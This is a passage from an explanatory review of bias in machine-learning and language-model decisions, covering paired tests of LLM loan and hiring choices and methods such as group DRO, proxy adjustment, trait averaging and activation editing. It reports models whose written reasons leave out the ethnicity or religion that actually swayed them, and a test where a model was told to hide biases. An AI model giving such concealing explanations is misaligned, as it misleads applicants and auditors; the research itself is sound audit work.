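| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Formal language | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Admission | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish language skills | 4.0 | 11.8% |
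| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |

One pair of loan applications differed only by a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, and neither explanation mentioned religion. The stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, while the stated reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt-to-income ratio.

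Another pair of applications varied the applicant's ethnicity. The applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 who wanted a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer would have to see both to notice the double standard.

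Every gender effect that the program reported favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. This was true in lending as well as hiring, but not in the mortgage test described earlier. The contrast is some evidence that models treat a statement about a person's ethnicity differently from a statistic about the area, although the mortgage test used smaller models.

The search also found effects that a tester with a fixed list of protected traits would have missed. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally or seemed proficient in English. In one case, Gemma 3 27B treated a holiday as a "significant red flag" in a casually written application but approved a formal version of the same request. English proficiency carries information about national origin, so under the working definition these models were using a proxy. QwQ-32B may also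 have used one when it preferred Spanish speakers for an IT job that didn't require Spanish. A follow-up test suggested that this preference was partly ethnic or cultural, not just a preference for multilingual applicants.

### How much do stated reasons leave out?

Written reasoning does not conceal everything. Arcuschin and colleagues report that many other concepts had significant effects but that the models openly discussed them, including where a candidate lived and whether they had international experience. In lending, the tables list religion as an unverbalised bias only for Claude Sonnet 4, and as a factor that the reasoning cited for the other six models. (As the procedure is described, the program drops some concepts before it tests them, so not every openly cited factor necessarily changed decisions.)

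Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models. Its ordinary responses mentioned one race-related concept 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, its reasoning sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour because it "adds diversity value". In lending, its reasoning often mentioned the applicant's background and described it as irrelevant.

That last habit reveals a weakness in the measure, because the program counts a factor as cited even when the reasoning dismisses it. A model could write that ethnicity is irrelevant, base its decision partly on ethnicity, and still be counted as having disclosed its influence. Such an explanation would be worse for an applicant than silence, because it would be false and not just incomplete.

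The program can also err in the opposite direction, by reporting an unverbalised bias when a model's reasoning cited ethnicity every time it affected the decision. The models chose their words partly at random, and each gave only one answer to each version, so some decisions would have flipped even if the two applications had been identical. Suppose 100 pairs flip, 60 in favour of the minority applicant and 40 against, and 80 of these flips are random. If the reasoning cites ethnicity in all of the other 20 pairs but none of the random ones, the citation rate is only 20%, and the program would report an unverbalised bias.

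This objection probably doesn't explain why the reasoning so rarely mentions the attribute in the clearest cases. For the effect of ethnicity on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, the published figures imply that roughly 150 of 1,490 pairs flipped, about 120 in favour of the minority version and 30 against. Random flips should be about equally common in both directions, so chance can't easily account for more than 60 of them. A citation rate of 1.7% is two or three pairs, far fewer than the 90 or so that remain. The objection doesn't affect Karvonen and Marks's result either, because they found no mentions at all. The 12.4% for religion is less certain.

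A third of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for results that passed such a strict test. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a formula for two separate groups of applicants. That formula ignores the pairing, so it tends to exaggerate the uncertainty.

Arcuschin and colleagues also describe their effect sizes as lower bounds, because their strict threshold removes borderline results. The threshold is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but not to think the biases they found are larger than reported. Keeping only results that pass a high threshold tends to make the remaining estimates too large.

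The program did well in a test where the researchers knew the right answers. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain applicants, and either to conceal this or to state it. The program detected 34 of the 40 concealed biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 stated ones. It missed six concealed biases because it wrongly classified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the concealed factor.

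Training a model to reason does not seem to make it state more of its biases. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, and Qwen2.5-32B, a related model that was not, had the same number of unverbalised biases in lending. The program also dropped almost the same share of concepts for each because the model's reasoning cited them (97.0% and 97.2%). This comparison covers only two models on one task. All seven models in the main study are also about a year or more behind the strongest models of late 2026, so newer models may do better or worse.

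### Refusals and stereotyped associations

A model can also appear fair because it refuses to answer. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many fairness tests treat a refusal as a good result. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models which of several demographic groups best fitted various roles, some flattering and some not. The models often refused. When the researchers altered the models' internal calculations to make refusals less likely, the models' answers were spread very unevenly across groups and often followed stereotypes. The researchers conclude that safety training had suppressed these associations without removing them.

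The study's method probably exaggerates how strong the associations are, because a model that leans only slightly towards one of ten groups may still name that group every time if it has to choose. Refusing is also the right response to a question about which religion or nationality is most likely to commit a crime. Still, the study shows that a refusal is not evidence that a model lacks such associations.

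*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, a 2025 study by Bai, Wang and colleagues, found a similar gap without changing the models' internal calculations. It concluded that models can pass a test that asks about groups directly and still associate those groups with stereotypes. The study adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to infer people's associations from how quickly they pair words or pictures. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, the adapted test revealed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Himelstein and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, in which GPT-4 declined to choose on 98% of questions from BBQ, the stereotype test mentioned earlier. That result is weak evidence of what the model would do in a task where it has to accept or reject someone.

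A model's associations don't reliably predict its decisions either. In most of the recent hiring tests, models favoured minority applicants, whereas simply acting on negative stereotypes would have led them to reject those applicants more often. An association test can suggest which groups to investigate, but an auditor has to test a hiring or lending system's decisions to find out whether it treats people differently.

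### Access for testing

Paired tests revealed the effects of ethnicity, religion and writing style even though the models' reasoning rarely mentioned them. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' central claim, since the testers could find these effects by running the models without understanding them. It also supports Barocas and Selbst's warning, because someone who had only the explanations would have seen plausible financial judgements.

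Explanations are still useful. If a model's reasoning openly mentions a protected trait, an auditor has good reason to investigate, and a rejected applicant can use a stated reason to correct a factual mistake. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a trait, that is weak evidence that the trait didn't affect the decision, and in the mortgage test, the stated reasons for denial sometimes had no basis in the application. Tools that explain a model's decisions after the fact can also miss its reliance on a protected trait.

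Testers need extensive access. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that, if a fifth of decisions flip, a test of a single concept with 200 pairs will reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. With 1,600 pairs, the smallest gap it can reliably detect is about 3 points, or almost 5 if the tester checks many concepts and so needs a stricter threshold. A rejected applicant who submitted a few altered applications would learn almost nothing, but a regulator or researcher who could submit thousands would have a reasonable chance of detecting effects of the size found here.

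The tester also needs access to the system that the employer or lender uses. Gaps can depend on details of the prompt, so a test of the same language model could give the wrong answer if it used a different prompt or was run before an update.

Paired tests can miss discrimination by proxy, however many an auditor runs. If a lender's model has no input for race, changing an applicant's recorded race can't change the decision, however much the model relies on postcodes. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, argue that studies of the effect of race miss this kind of unfairness. They propose measuring *unjustified* disparities instead, such as when a hiring process favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone considered group membership. To do this, an auditor needs records of applicants'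 groups, their qualifications and the decisions they received.

A law that requires a lender to explain each decision gives applicants something they can check and dispute. But the law won't reliably reveal discrimination unless someone independent can also run the lender's model and see its records, because the explanation for one applicant doesn't show how the model would have treated another.

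## Removing shortcuts and proxies, and what it costs

Once a test reveals a shortcut or a proxy, a developer can change the training method, the inputs, how the model calculates its predictions, or the activity inside the model. Corrections for shortcuts work well when the developer can name the unwanted feature and has enough examples where it points to the wrong answer. Corrections for proxies can also work but often lower accuracy, and some of the most precise ones require data on the protected trait.

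### Training for the worst-served group

The 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds also adapted a training method to this problem, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). Instead of the average loss over all examples, group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the n_g examples in group g

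The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the network using the weighted losses.

Group DRO does little for a large network that has memorised its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. With ordinary settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder, raised it to 84.6%. Models tend to generalise worse on small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, and adding it raised worst-group accuracy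 to 90.5%.

Group DRO needs a group label, such as "waterbird on land", for every training example. Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this requirement in *Just Train Twice*. Their method trains one network briefly, then trains a second network with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. A network that had learned only the background would misclassify 240 of the Waterbirds training photographs. Counting each one 19 times would give them about as much total weight as the other 4,555. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%.

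Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, freeze all of a network except the last layer, which they retrain on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, preferably ones the network has not seen before. This gave a worst-group accuracy of about 93% on Waterbirds. The result suggests that a standard network learns to represent the bird, but its last layer gives the background too much weight.

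### How much the methods depend on group labels

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but the developer must choose when to stop the first network and how much extra weight to give the examples it misclassifies. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which does require group labels. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues reran the method without those labels in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026). Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 71.2%, barely above the 69.1% of standard training.

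Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, made a similar comparison. The table gives worst-group accuracy without group labels, with the figure from Gourabathina and colleagues first and the one from Zheng and colleagues second:

| Method | Waterbirds | Hair colour (celebrity photographs) | Chest X-rays (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% / 80.3% | 57.6% / 45.6% | 41.7% / 22.0% |
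| Just Train Twice | 71.2% / 86.7% | 48.3% / 40.6% | 60.4% / 60.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% / 90.3% | 73.7% / 72.2% | 75.8% / 72.7% |
| The researchers' own method | 90.1% / 90.8% | 82.8% / 83.4% | 75.3% / 75.0% |

On the hair-colour task, Just Train Twice did worse than standard training in both studies. Just Train Twice's second Waterbirds figure, 86.7%, is identical to the one Liu and colleagues published, so it may not come from a run without group labels.

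Last-layer retraining held up better, but the Waterbirds result makes the problem look easier than it is. Zheng and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of the validation set, using only class labels. That set already splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the bird. The celebrity photographs are not balanced this way, and last-layer retraining reached 72.2% on them, compared with about 88% in the original study, which used group labels.

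Each team's own method also works mainly on the last layer. Gourabathina and colleagues look for directions in the network's features along which the network gives the correct label a low probability, and correct its output only along those directions. Zheng and colleagues look for features that lead the network to give the same answer for images from different classes, and retrain the last layer not to predict from them. The similar results are encouraging, but developers usually tune a new method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

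Improving accuracy on the worst group can lower average accuracy. In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on the X-rays by about 34 points but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.1%. On Waterbirds, it raised both.

A developer may also label some groups and overlook others. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, however a population is divided into groups, omitting at least one of them from group DRO has one of two results. Either standard training would have been just as good for the remaining groups, or group DRO can produce a model that serves the omitted group worse than standard training would. The theorem does not imply that every overlooked group suffers, and in their experiments group DRO with incomplete labels still did much better than standard training. On the X-rays, group DRO using only race labels had a worst-group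 accuracy of 69.6% across combinations of race and gender, compared with 41.7% for standard training.

Complete labels don't guarantee a lasting correction either, since networks that researchers had made fairer in Boston were sometimes less fair at other hospitals.

### When the exceptions are very rare

The rarest group in Waterbirds has 56 training photographs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested corrections with far fewer. For most tasks they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with a shortcut that matched the label 98% of the time. Each of the two exceptional groups then had eight training images and two validation images. The exception was a real dataset of ovarian follicles, which was larger and less skewed. The researchers first trained a standard network and then tried to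 correct it. These are some of the worst-group accuracies when the methods had correct group labels (the method in the last column does not need them):

| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
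| Blond or not | Sex | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour tint | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of a follicle | Size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Last-layer retraining had only 32 images for most tasks, all from the original training data. The network usually classified all of them correctly before retraining, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. Retraining worked much better for the follicles, where it used 372 images, of which the network had classified 81.6% correctly. Group DRO may have been at a similar disadvantage, because its inventors use it to train a network from the start. The results show that these methods can fail when data is scarce, which is compatible with their earlier success on larger datasets.

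The method in the last column, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, creates the missing examples. An image generator edits each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, for instance, the edited picture joins the training data with its old label. This method, which Bender helped develop, had the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. But the teacher in the experiments was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so the method had help that the others did not.

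Two validation images per rare group are too few to choose between models. A network that is right 40% of the time on such a group has a 16% chance of classifying both images correctly. If a developer tries 50 settings and each produces a network with that accuracy, about eight would, on average, classify both images correctly.

Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically, using a tool that clusters heatmaps showing which parts of each image affected the network's answer. The tool gave consistently accurate labels only for the squares, and they could not obtain usable labels for four of the nine datasets. In one case it grouped tissue images by a black bar that appeared only in healthy samples, which was a possible shortcut but not the one the researchers were trying to remove.

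### Dropping or adjusting an input

When a lender's reviewers decide that a column is a proxy, the lender usually drops it. The model then loses the column's information about repayment, and other columns can partly replace it as a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes adjusting the column instead. One of its examples is the length of a person's credit history, which helps predict repayment but can reveal age. A lender could cap the value so that very long histories no longer identify older applicants.

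The paper's *feature adjuster* learns such changes automatically. Write x for the proxy and o for the applicant's other inputs. The adjusted value is

x′ = x + g(o)

where g is a small neural network or a set of boosted trees. Training chooses g to keep two quantities small. One is a smooth version of the highest share of group members found by the distributional proxy test. The other is the average squared size of the correction, multiplied by a constant that the developer chooses. The lender needs applicants' group membership to train g but not to use it.

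Sharma tested the adjuster on Californian census data, in a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Low education was a proxy for the category "some other race", which made up 11.7% of the population but about 29% of people without a high-school diploma. (The test used a much lower standard of evidence than the 19 discussed earlier.)

| Version of the education column | Highest share of group members | AUC gained over dropping the column |
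|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, moderate setting | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, strongest setting | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Original plus heavy random noise | 19.5% | −0.0003 |

Adjusting the column kept between half and three quarters of its value and removed most of the concentration. It worked much better than adding noise to the column.

Sharma accepts that the method does not deal with proxies formed by several columns together, but the problem is more serious than that. The lender's model receives both the adjusted column x′ and the other inputs o, and g depends only on o. A flexible model could therefore compute g(o), subtract it from x′ and recover the original column exactly. Together, the inputs contain exactly as much information about group membership as before. Some of the accuracy that the adjusted column preserves may come from the model partly undoing the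 adjustment. An adjusted column could satisfy a reviewer who examines one variable at a time, but it does not show that the model has stopped using the proxy.

### When removal helps one group and harms another

Dropping a spurious feature can also lower accuracy, and may do so only for some groups. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2021) studied linear models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

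A small example shows what can happen. Suppose a borrower's true rating, measured in points above a baseline, is

2 × income + savings + job security

and a neighbourhood score equals income + savings − job security. The score adds nothing for someone who knows the other three. But in the lender's small training set, everyone has savings and job security of zero, so income and the neighbourhood score are always equal. Gradient descent divides the weight between them and gives each a weight of 1. Without the score, income would have a weight of 2. Now consider two new borrowers with an income of 1:

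| Borrower | True rating | Prediction with the score | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings 1, job security 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Savings 0, job security 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The neighbourhood score happens to reflect savings correctly but job security incorrectly, so removing it harms the first borrower and helps the second. If one group consists mostly of people like the first borrower and another mostly of people like the second, removing the score makes predictions worse for the first group and better for the second.

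Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even in balanced data, where the feature is equally common with every label. Removal can also make a model rely more on other spurious features. They found similar effects in nonlinear models that classified celebrity photographs and detected toxic comments.

Their remedy uses a model that has the spurious feature to predict labels for additional unlabelled cases, then trains a second model to make the same predictions without that feature. This preserves overall accuracy, but it is a poor remedy for a proxy. In the example, the second model would learn 2 × income + savings − job security, which gives every borrower the same prediction as before. The neighbourhood score would still determine the lender's decisions without being an input.

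### Scoring applications against a rubric

A developer can also give the model only information that experts consider relevant. Isley and colleagues did this with the master's applications in which they had artificially raised men's scores and lowered women's. With admissions staff, they wrote a rubric of 396 items on topics such as coursework, work experience and the contents of recommendation letters. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored each application on every item, and a linear model learned to predict the altered admissions scores from those item scores.

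The rubric scores contained little information about gender. A model predicting gender from them had an AUC of 0.617, compared with 0.996 for a model using the embeddings. Replacing names, pronouns and other gendered words before calculating the embeddings lowered the embedding model's AUC only to 0.813.

In the paired test, the rubric model showed almost no gender bias, however much the researchers had altered the scores. The embedding model admitted almost no women when the altered scores favoured men most strongly. When each model admitted the top 20% of applicants, the rubric model's class was the most balanced by gender and had the highest original scores. Giving a model both the embeddings and the rubric improved its predictions of the altered scores but worsened its predictions of the original ones, because the embeddings helped it reproduce the bias.

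*Orthogonalisation*, which removes the correlation between each embedding feature and gender, worked less well. It pushes the gender mix of the admitted class towards that of the applicants, even if one group is better qualified. The resulting class had lower scores than the one the rubric model selected, and some bias remained in the paired test.

The study probably shows the rubric at its best, because staff from the programme helped to write it and the researchers treated the programme's own scores as the correct ones. A rubric written elsewhere might leave out something important. Writing one also takes a lot of expert time.

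A rubric cannot correct biased labels if the bias concerns something the rubric measures. For example, if reviewers undervalue public service, and women more often have public service experience, the model will learn to undervalue it too. A paired test that changes only names and gendered words will not detect this. When Isley and colleagues instead rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, the rubric model still passed the paired test, but the quality of its admitted class fell as the reward grew.

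### Averaging over the trait

The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that removes a proxy's borrowed weight without removing the proxy. It may seem paradoxical, because the developer starts by including the protected trait:

1. Fit the model with the trait s as well as the other inputs x. Call the result f(x, s).
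2. For each new person, calculate the prediction for every possible value of s.
3. Average these predictions, weighting each value by its share of the whole population:

prediction(x) = Σₛ P(s) · f(x, s)

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) apply the same formula in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*. In the best model without the trait, P(s | x), the chance that someone with inputs x has the trait, replaces P(s). This makes predictions depend on a person's likely group, as inferred from the other inputs. Pope and Sydnor's method removes that inference by using the same population shares for everyone.

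In the earlier lending example, group A had an average rating of 70 and group B one of 60, and the neighbourhood flag had no effect of its own. When the lender deleted the group, the model subtracted 6 points for the flag. When it includes the group, the flag's weight is zero, and averaging over two equally large groups gives everyone a prediction of 65:

| Model | Points subtracted for the flag | Gap in average predictions | Squared error added within each group |
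|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the group | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Deletes the group | 6 | 3.6 | 16 |
| Includes the group, then averages | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The last column shows the resulting error: every prediction is now 5 points away from the average of the person's group, because the difference between the groups is real in this example. If the difference came from biased ratings instead, the averaged model would rank people correctly.

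Pope and Sydnor's method keeps whatever effect a feature has on its own. Suppose that living in the neighbourhood really lowers a borrower's rating by 4 points in both groups. A model that leaves out group membership would subtract 10 points for the flag, while the averaged model would subtract 4. Average predictions for the groups would still differ by 2.4 points, because more members of group B live there. The method therefore removes proxy discrimination in the statistical sense but does not make outcomes equal. It works as well on 100 weak flags as on one strong flag, so nobody has to decide in advance which features are proxies.

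The method works only if the model can separate the trait's effect from the proxy's. If everyone in group B had the flag and nobody in group A did, the model could not distinguish the two effects from the data. A penalty on large weights causes a milder version of the same problem, because it tends to spread the trait's effect across the trait and its proxies, and the averaging does not remove the part assigned to the proxies.

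The legal difficulty is that the lender has to collect the trait and use it in training. American lenders can generally collect race only for mortgages, and an estimate based on applicants' addresses would depend on the neighbourhood, making the effects of race and neighbourhood harder to separate. Training on race is also a use of race, although a lender could argue that the finished model treats applicants with the same details identically, whatever their race. Sharma, whose adjuster also needs the trait during development, notes that it is unsettled whether the law permits such uses.

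Averaging can also mislead when the trait stands in for missing information. Isley and colleagues tried averaging on text by taking the mean of the predictions for the male and female versions of each application, which guarantees a perfect result in their paired test. But the embedding model's slight preference for women had apparently made up for qualifications missing from the embeddings. Without this preference, the model admitted fewer women and a less well-prepared class than the rubric model did. Recording the missing qualifications was the better correction in that case.

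### Editing a language model's activations

An employer that uses a language model cannot simply fit it again with race as an extra column, and instructions not to discriminate proved unreliable. Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it reads a text. Their method, *affine concept editing*, has four steps:

1. **Average.** Run the model on artificial prompts about people whose names suggest that they are Black or White, and calculate the average activations for each group at every layer.
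2. **Find a direction.** Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u. Do the same for men and women.
3. **Find the midpoint.** Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and call the point halfway between them b.
4. **Edit.** When the model reads a real application, move every activation v to the midpoint along u, at every layer and every position in the text:

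v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. If White names average 1 along u and Black names average 3, the midpoint is 2, and the edit moves an activation at 2.8 to 2. The rest of the activation stays the same. This resembles Pope and Sydnor's method, since every applicant gets the same neutral value for the trait.

In the realistic hiring prompts, race had changed acceptance rates by up to about 12 percentage points. The edit reduced that gap to below 2.5 points in every case and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had used other cues to find the directions. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt was reworded.

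The cost depended on the model. These are the scores on MMLU, a broad test of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Model | Points lost | Score without the edit | Score with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A simpler edit, which set the position along u to zero instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings without bias, affine concept editing changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

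This is the best result so far for language models in hiring, but few employers could use the method today because it requires access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women. The edit removes information along only one direction for each trait, so a model could still represent race in another way that these tests did not detect.

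### Accuracy for every group and freedom from proxies

Sometimes one correction removes both a shortcut and a proxy. In the hair-colour task, sex was both, and training the network to rely on it less made its answers more accurate for blond men.

Suppose, by contrast, that the lender uses group DRO to protect whichever of groups A and B has the higher error, but does not give the model group membership as an input. The model will still subtract the full 6 points for the flag, because using it adds 16 to the squared error in each group, while ignoring it adds 25. A developer who judged the model by its error in the worst group would therefore consider the proxy an improvement.

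By contrast, Pope and Sydnor's method removes the 6 points but increases the error in both groups. A model can also be free of proxies and still depend on a shortcut. Averaging the skin-lesion classifier's predictions over patients' race would not reduce its reliance on surgical ink, and the classifier would still fail in a clinic that didn't use ink markings.
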